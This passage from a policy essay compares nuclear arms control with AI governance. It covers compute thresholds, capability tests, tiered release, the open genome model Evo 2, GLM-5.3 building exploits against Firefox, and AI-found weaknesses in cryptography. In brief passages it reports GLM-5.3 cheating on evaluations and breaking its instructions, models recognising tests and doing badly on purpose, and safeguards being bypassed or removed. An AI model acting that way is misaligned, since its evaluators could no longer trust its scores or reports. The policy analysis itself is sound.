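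Neither government wanted an agreement enough to overcome these problems. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

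### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. Five years later, governments created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to carry out what *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, gave the agency its main job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian programmes. In return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had already tested bombs kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

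*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the inspectors' main task as noticing in time if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from civilian use. The treaty therefore draws a different line from the consultants'. It does not reserve enrichment for an international authority, and members may run plants the consultants considered dangerous as long as inspectors can account for the material.

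Barnard and colleagues had seen no prospect of security in such a system. It has worked better than they feared, since most countries that could have built a bomb have not done so. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built its own. The treaty also did not have to disarm the superpowers, the case that worried the consultants most.

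Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to advise on AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, explains why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

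That may be harder for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can survive an attack and strike back, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

### Uranium, chips and weights

The consultants' plan relied on uranium being indispensable for both bombs and atomic power. An authority that controlled uranium would therefore control every later step in producing either. They admitted that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

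AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips. Hatz discusses work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips partly because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. A study by Baker suggests that governments could verify an AI treaty about as manageably as a nuclear one if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early enough. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and a trained model no longer needs the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

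Model weights are closer to the clay than to the uranium. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, because stolen plutonium is no longer in the store. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The thief also doesn't need two or three years to process the copy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

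Denaturing has no good equivalent in AI either. It was plausible because a bomb and a power station need somewhat different properties from the same material, so an added isotope could make the material unusable in a bomb but still usable in a power station. A dual-use AI capability, such as finding software flaws, is the same skill whether it is used for attack or defence. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards without an industrial plant like the one at Oak Ridge.

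Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that the nuclear world has never faced anything like the public release of AI models. A president who launches a missile causes the harm directly, but when the head of an AI company releases a model, other people may later use it to cause harm. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about individual power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, a rule that most Americans dislike and some other nuclear powers do not share. Gibbons sees a similar danger in a few company heads deciding when to release powerful models. This is a reason to oppose any central project that one person could control.

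Another difference is that in 1946 the American government owned the whole industry it was offering to hand over, and commercial atomic power did not yet exist. Private companies build most AI today, and businesses worldwide depend on it. Closing the dangerous part would therefore take away something people already use.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison is still useful for understanding how governments behave, though not for comparing materials. A plan that preserves the leader's advantage will look unfair to its rival, whatever the leader's motives. An American or allied AI project would repeat Baruch's mistake if it sought an agreement with China only after building a large lead. So would an agreement that required China to reveal its data centres before the United States gave up anything.

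Nuclear history also gives some support to limited rules over a monopoly, since governments accepted only the limited rules. The evidence is weak because, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, the early nuclear years are a single case that one large shock could have changed. They also show that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical plans respectable, although much of the support is shallow and soon fades. Panda therefore wants engineers to develop ways of verifying an AI agreement before politicians are ready for one, although he expects politics to remain the main obstacle. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home more urgent than designing international frameworks.

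Secrecy is unlikely to protect a single project's lead for long. The Manhattan Project was heavily guarded, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Officials also misjudged what was safe to publish. Groves supported releasing a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945 because he believed it would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that even if an AI project had security as good as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, its rivals would be close behind and it would have little time for safety research at the end.

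The consultants' doubts about inspectors apply even more strongly to AI, because AI changes faster than nuclear engineering did. The people who enforce the line between dangerous and safe models need to do their own research and understand the latest methods as well as the developers do. This doesn't require a monopoly, because governments could pay for that research while several companies continued to build models.

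The consultants' test is harder to reuse. Its best feature is that it doesn't depend on intentions, and a regulator could likewise ask what a model would let a malicious user do. But the consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the problems of making a weapon, even if somebody had to alter the plant first. They could be that strict because few activities outside the atomic industry involved uranium. A general-purpose model can help with many tasks, and anyone with its weights can alter it, so the same test would classify as dangerous many models that are now open.

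## Drawing the line between frontier and ordinary AI

The consultants of 1946 could sort atomic work by the materials it used. AI models have no equally convenient marker, so regulators and developers need something else to measure if they are to tell the two tiers apart, as the fourth premise of the argument for centralising requires. Lawmakers and companies have tried four criteria: the computing used in training, what a model can do in tests, how far it is behind the best models, and what it is meant for.

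| Line based on | Example | Harmless models it restricts | Dangerous models it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | Large models without dangerous skills | Small, efficient or specialised models |
| Measured capability | Companies' safety frameworks | Models that score well but give attackers little practical help | Models that did worse in the test than they could have |
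| Distance behind the leader | OpenAI's comparison before it released GPT-OSS | Leading models, even if none of them is dangerous | Dangerous models that better ones have overtaken |
| Intended use | The EU's list of high-risk uses | Products in sensitive fields that could never cause mass harm | General-purpose models that criminals misuse |

### Training compute

A compute threshold is the easiest line to apply. Developers can use the number of chips and how long they will run to estimate the total operations before training starts, then compare that estimate with the legal threshold.

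The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

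Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only below the threshold. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that a model loses this exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not exempt open models.

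Neither law prohibits publishing the weights of models above its threshold. The thresholds determine who has to test and report, so misclassifying a model leads to an unnecessary audit or a missed one. In a two-tier system, the same mistake would mean that a harmless model is closed or a dangerous one is released.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

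The threshold itself is less settled. France and Germany wanted to raise it in 2025 to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for 2026. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The version of the Act dated 27 July still had the original number.

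### The same capability with less computing

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. Other developers can then reach the same capability with less computing each year.

| Time | Operations needed | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁵ | Applies | Does not apply |
| One year later | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Applies | Does not apply |
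| Two years later | About 6 × 10²⁴ | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The EU threshold stops applying once efficiency has improved fivefold, which takes about 18 months (3^1.46 ≈ 5). After that, the Commission would have to designate each new model of this kind individually. California's threshold never applies, because the model would have taken 10²⁶ operations only if somebody had built it at least seven or eight months earlier.

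The computing needed to match a given model can fall much faster than this. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 within six months with about an eleventh of the computing, so by Epoch's estimates the EU's presumption applies to GPT-5 but not to Kimi K2.5.

The number of operations is also a poor guide to skills that developers add late in training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

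Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports that when a different company does the additional training, the AI Office normally treats it as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original computing. For the model in the example, a third is 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore use more computing to alter the model than it takes for a new one to pass the EU threshold, and still have none of a developer's duties. However, the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only a guide.

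A fixed compute threshold thus becomes less accurate over time, because more harmless models exceed it as budgets grow, and models with dangerous capabilities can fall below it as efficiency improves. Some biological models with such capabilities have been below it from the start. Regulators can still use the threshold as an easy first filter to decide which models to test.

### Measured capability

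A capability test lets regulators measure a model's danger more directly. They choose a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and write tasks that an attacker would have to complete. They set a score that counts as dangerous and see whether the model reaches it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic used an internal scale of this kind in 2025 to flag Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 makes large developers describe their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds.

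The score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 the 869 tasks of ExploitGym, another test of building attacks. The model completed 105 of them with a limit of two hours per task and 130 with a limit of six. If a regulator had set the line at 120, the same model would have been ordinary in the short test and dangerous in the long one. A criminal can let it run for longer than either, and can fine-tune it first. OpenAI tried to allow for this before releasing GPT-OSS by deliberately training the model to carry out malicious tasks, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

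Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. But Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers. Z.ai tried to prevent this in its own tests by deleting the software's change history and blocking most of the internet, so that the model could not look up the answers.

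A harder problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this had become more common. A model that recognised a test and did badly on purpose would look ordinary, and testers might have no reason to doubt the result. They can check for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps, but outside testers often cannot fine-tune a closed model.

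Even with a reliable score, it would still be unclear where to draw the line. Özcan and colleagues compare two studies of AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that users still needed considerable expertise. RAND was much more worried, mainly because it had examined general-purpose models, while the National Academies had concentrated on specialised design tools.

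### Distance behind the leader

Regulators could instead restrict only the models closest to the frontier, for example those within six months of the best one. The EU's AI Act is partly based on this idea. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to update the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training is therefore a rough proxy for being near the frontier.

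OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS after concluding that the model was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a "moving target" and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision.

Including closed models in the comparison makes the standard too lenient, because only a closed model's developer can block a dangerous user. Comparing new models only with open ones avoids this problem, but then the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. For example, once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, any model no better at hacking would pass.

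Regulators would also need to know how good the companies' unreleased models are, or they would underestimate the distance.

### Intended use

The EU regulates many AI applications by their purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A developer states its system's purpose and checks that purpose against eight categories of high-risk use, including recruitment and policing. If the system falls into one of these categories, the developer must manage its risks, check its data and arrange for human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months.

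This makes sense for harms that depend on the application. A very simple program can reject job applicants unfairly, and making it more capable may not make it more dangerous. For the same reason, the list does little to separate frontier AI from ordinary AI. It includes software that could never cause a catastrophe, and a criminal will not declare that they intend to attack a power station.

Developers can also restrict uses through their licences, but they have trouble enforcing these restrictions. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. That may give Z.ai some influence over large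 cloud companies, but it doesn't affect criminal gangs.

Rules about use can also miss what happens inside AI companies. An article in Lawfare criticises approaches that focus on deployment for this reason, since some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal test.

### Relative and absolute lines

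In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. She thinks much of the debate confuses the two. A frontier target is a relative line that moves up as the leading developers advance, while a fixed-capability target is an absolute line that stays at some level of harm, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox.

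Under a relative line, even the most dangerous capabilities would eventually reach the open tier as long as the frontier kept moving, whatever distance regulators chose. Epoch's general index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If regulators restricted every model within 14 points of the leader, a new capability would reach the open tier about a year after the leader had it. Restricting models within 28 points would make the wait about two years.

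An absolute line has the opposite problem. Suppose regulators draw it at what the leading model can do today, and a typical new model is 28 points behind. In two years the typical new model will cross the line, and most new models will be closed from then on. The open tier will consist mainly of old models and deliberately weak ones, even though most people would use the newer models for harmless work.

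This argument assumes that dangerous skills improve along with useful ones. Some researchers hope to separate them through machine unlearning, which means erasing selected knowledge from a trained model. If it worked, a developer could remove knowledge of viruses before publishing a model. Özcan and colleagues consider the method promising but immature, because it is unclear whether the knowledge would stay erased if somebody retrained the model.

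An absolute line also becomes harder to enforce as the models that cross it get cheaper to train and run. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Governments would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anybody with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium was a bottleneck.

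The proposal to centralise development uses a relative line to reserve the frontier for one project and an absolute line to decide what stays open. The relative line is easier to enforce because few developers can afford to be at the frontier.

### The line as a delay

Toner proposes that we stop expecting the line to hold permanently. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control hinders beneficial uses.

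The buffer can start before the capability exists, if people can forecast it clearly. Suppose open models match a new skill six months after the leaders reach it. If testers see the skill coming four months early, defenders have ten months to prepare. If open developers then agree to wait another two months, defenders have a year. Toner supports both ways of gaining time, including limited restrictions on new models.

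For computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

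Many of these measures would take longer than the buffers that restrictions alone provide. AISI's latest estimate of the gap in computer security is four to seven months, long enough to fix many individual flaws but not to replace the old software in every hospital. Early forecasts matter even more in biology. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known pathogens, so Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

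Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. AI may advance so fast that several dangers arrive together, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. Her argument also applies only to misuse. Society has often adapted to criminals with better tools, but it has no experience with machines that are more capable than people and might escape human control. Someone who wants to centralise development mainly to prevent an AI takeover could accept everything Toner says about misuse and still favour centralisation.

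### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. It announced the model on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards.

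A delay like this leaves time to cancel the release, gives defenders notice that a stronger tool is coming, and lets partners look for flaws in their own software first. Axios also reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel.

Two weeks is too short for much else. The US government's testing centre took 22 days to assess the previous model, GLM-5.2, after its release, according to CAISI (2026). If the centre had received GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, it would have finished on 5 September, eight days too late. It actually published its assessment on 17 September, and Irregular's results appeared in late October. Defenders also need time to write fixes, and their customers need time to install them.

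The extra work on safeguards seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues reported that, in simulated attacks by Anthropic's researchers, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models.

Anthropic had announced a model with similar skills in April, so defenders had four to five months before anybody could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. A fixed wait is mostly a courtesy to defenders, and would be more useful if its length depended on something they needed to finish, such as an outside assessment or repairs to the most serious flaws.

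### Tiered release

Many models would be hard to place in a system with only two tiers. Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access, with more openness for models whose developers can demonstrate that they are safe:

- Most models would stay open to everyone, after a risk assessment.
- Some models above a danger threshold would be available for download only to verified researchers. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already check their users in this way.
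- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a protected environment that does not give them the weights.
- A few models might be too dangerous for any form of open access.

This would make sorting errors less harmful, because a scientist could still study a model that regulators had closed unnecessarily. A model could also move to a more open level as safeguards improved. But at the level for verified downloads, one dishonest or careless researcher could leak the weights, as happened with the first LLaMA. The sandbox is safer, although somebody has to pay for it and run it, and researchers can do only what its operator allows.

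The system also shifts the burden of proof to developers. The companies that signed the open letter in July wanted restrictions to follow demonstrated harms, whereas Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before release. A developer could do this with a safety case, a set of precise claims about the model supported by evidence that others can check. The mandatory tests Amodei calls for have the same purpose.

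### Who decides

Developers mostly judge their own models, and they reach different conclusions. While Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions that did better on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure the same risks as Anthropic's private tests. Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks of GPT-OSS's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models with similar capabilities without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

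Governments could apply one standard to everybody if they had enough experts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's article says some government review will probably be necessary in the United States, but warns against an arbitrary process with unknown standards and disputed legal authority. Under such a process, the article suggests, approval might depend on a company's relations with the government as much as on safety.

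Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing AI safety institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, whose classified knowledge would make the tests more realistic. They also note that the international body enforcing the chemical weapons ban has a scientific board to assess how new technology affects the treaty. A similar board could keep revising the tests as models change.

A centralised project would make it harder to find independent judges of where to draw the line, because it would employ most of the experts and benefit from closing any outside model that competed with its own. Its staff could advise, but somebody else would have to decide.

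## Specialised models and skills with two uses

In some fields, the same skill makes a model both useful and dangerous, so a developer can't remove or block the dangerous use without losing some of the useful one. This makes it harder to draw a line between dangerous and ordinary AI. Evo 2 is an open model of genetic sequences that biologists use to study disease. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can find software flaws and build attacks that use them. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were good enough at mathematics to help researchers find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

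The table shows which tier each would be in under the four ways of drawing the line, using the EU's compute threshold and a distance of six months.

| Line based on | Evo 2 | GLM-5.3 | The unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Open | Probably the same tier as GLM-5.2, a much weaker hacker | Almost certainly closed, like other leading models |
| Measured capability | Open as released, less clear after retraining | Closed | Closed if the test covers cryptography |
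| Distance behind the leader | Depends on which models count as its rivals | Just open | Closed until the frontier moves on |
| Intended use | Open | Open | Open |

### Models of genetic sequences

A genome is a long string made up of four chemical letters, repeated in varying order. The AI model Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter by training on 9.3 trillion of them, drawn from every major branch of life. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities, and published its weights, code and training data (Brixi and colleagues, 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

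Academic laboratories want such models because the models can predict which changes to a gene matter. If a doctor finds an unfamiliar mutation in a patient's BRCA1 gene, for example, nobody may know whether it raises the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 distinguished harmful BRCA1 mutations from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. But someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous would also need to know which changes matter. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people and might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

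Even the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, is small compared with frontier language models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each letter of training data, so this version took 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. A version with 7 billion parameters took about 10²³ operations. A threshold low enough to include that version would also include many harmless language models.

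The developers tried to make Evo 2 safer by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues tested the model as released on proteins from human viruses and found that its predictions were about as poor as guessing.

Other researchers then partly undid the exclusion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and gained a little skill at a more sensitive prediction, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and that the model may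 have held traces of it before that training.

A score of 0.6 is poor, and getting from a prediction on a computer to a working virus takes much more work. Leaving out data makes misuse harder, since an attacker needs the missing data and the expertise to retrain the model, but it can't make a published model permanently safe.

Some researchers therefore want to control the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science, proposes five levels of control, like the safety levels that laboratories use for handling microbes. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover a small amount of new data that links a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, and approved researchers would use it in secure computing environments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has developed a different approach, managed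 access, in which the checks on users depend on how dangerous a tool is. It is too late to apply managed access to Evo 2, because anyone can already download it. Controls on data could still limit what people add to the model, but only for data that nobody has published yet.

A central project for frontier models would do little to control specialised models like Evo 2, because a university group can train one. To prevent that, the project's monopoly would have to cover academic biology, where nearly all the work is harmless. Screening synthetic DNA orders and controlling a narrow set of data would interfere with far fewer people.

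A separate worry is that general models could guide a beginner through laboratory work. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025 and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

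But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, and the models have improved a great deal since. The trial also didn't test experts, who could do the most with a specialised model like Evo 2.

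Developers of general models can at least train them to refuse dangerous questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Even when an open model is trained to refuse, users can remove the refusals.

### Software flaws and the patch gap

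People who maintain software and people who want to attack it both need to find its flaws. AI models have helped Mozilla find them in its Firefox browser. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox 148 early in 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to approved defenders, then found 271 more, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 150.

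Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". Mozilla had previously aimed only to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. According to The Next Web, Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, said the flaws are finite and defenders can find them all. This may be right for a finished program, but Firefox's developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

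Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Firefox is open-source software, so a fix appears in the public code before most users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still have the old version. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

Exploiting known vulnerabilities used to be slow, expert work. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview independently turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks.

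In October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI showed that an open model could do similar work. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user could have lost files or passwords just by visiting the attacker's web page.

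GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 out of 6 cases and Mythos Preview in 8 out of 18, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 is better, because the successes were counted differently. GLM-5.3's were counted by Firefox release, and it needed to exploit only one of the many fixes in each release. Anthropic counted individual fixes for Mythos Preview.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including preparation and early tests. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after they spent about another $100,000, though a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed.

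No provider's safeguards blocked any of this work, even though the model did almost exactly what a real attacker would ask of it. A defender would ask for the same thing to find out how urgent a fix was, so a safeguard strict enough to stop the attacker would often stop the defender too.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public seven days before users get it, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to develop an attack from it has five to six and a half days to use that attack. At $1,000 a version, attacking every weekly release would cost about $52,000 a year, which an organised criminal gang could afford. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, shorten the testing period, and avoid fixing several flaws together if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private has a drawback for open-source projects,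 because outsiders cannot check them before release.

The capability test is the only one of the four methods that clearly puts GLM-5.3 in the closed tier. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of attack-building, while CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. The two organisations' methods give different results, but the difference is small compared with the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A six-month rule would have narrowly kept GLM-5.3 out of the closed tier, since Barry put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

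An American central project would not have kept GLM-5.3 off the internet, because its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese. Such a project could have given Mozilla early access to a strong model, but Anthropic did that while competing with several other developers. Faster updates would protect users against attacks built with models from any country.

### Mathematics and encryption

Mathematical skill is even harder to divide into useful and dangerous parts. Engineers, physicists and economists all need it, and hardly anyone has suggested keeping it out of open models. But public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a public network, depends on some mathematical problems being hard. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the result would take ordinary computers far too long. Nobody has proved that such problems must be hard. People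 trust them because experts have failed for decades to solve them, so a model much better at mathematics than they are could threaten everybody's privacy.

Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published these results openly because they did not affect any system in use.

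Cryptographers also learn which methods to trust through such research. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought "this could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods that should withstand future quantum computers, and it is much better to discover that a method is weak before everyone has adopted it. Green also pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anybody can check a complete attack by running it, but subtler results often need experts to check them. Strong models therefore add to the demand for human cryptographers, at least for now.

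The next discovery did affect systems in use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the main American post-quantum standards, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

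### How the companies disclosed the weaknesses

A browser's maker can usually fix a flaw and send out the repair, but nobody can repair a weakness in the mathematics, so every affected system has to switch to a different method. The companies therefore told the US government first and agreed with it what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

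*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces these conversations to the summer. Unnamed sources told VandeHei that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported unexpectedly fast progress to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes having requested a pause.

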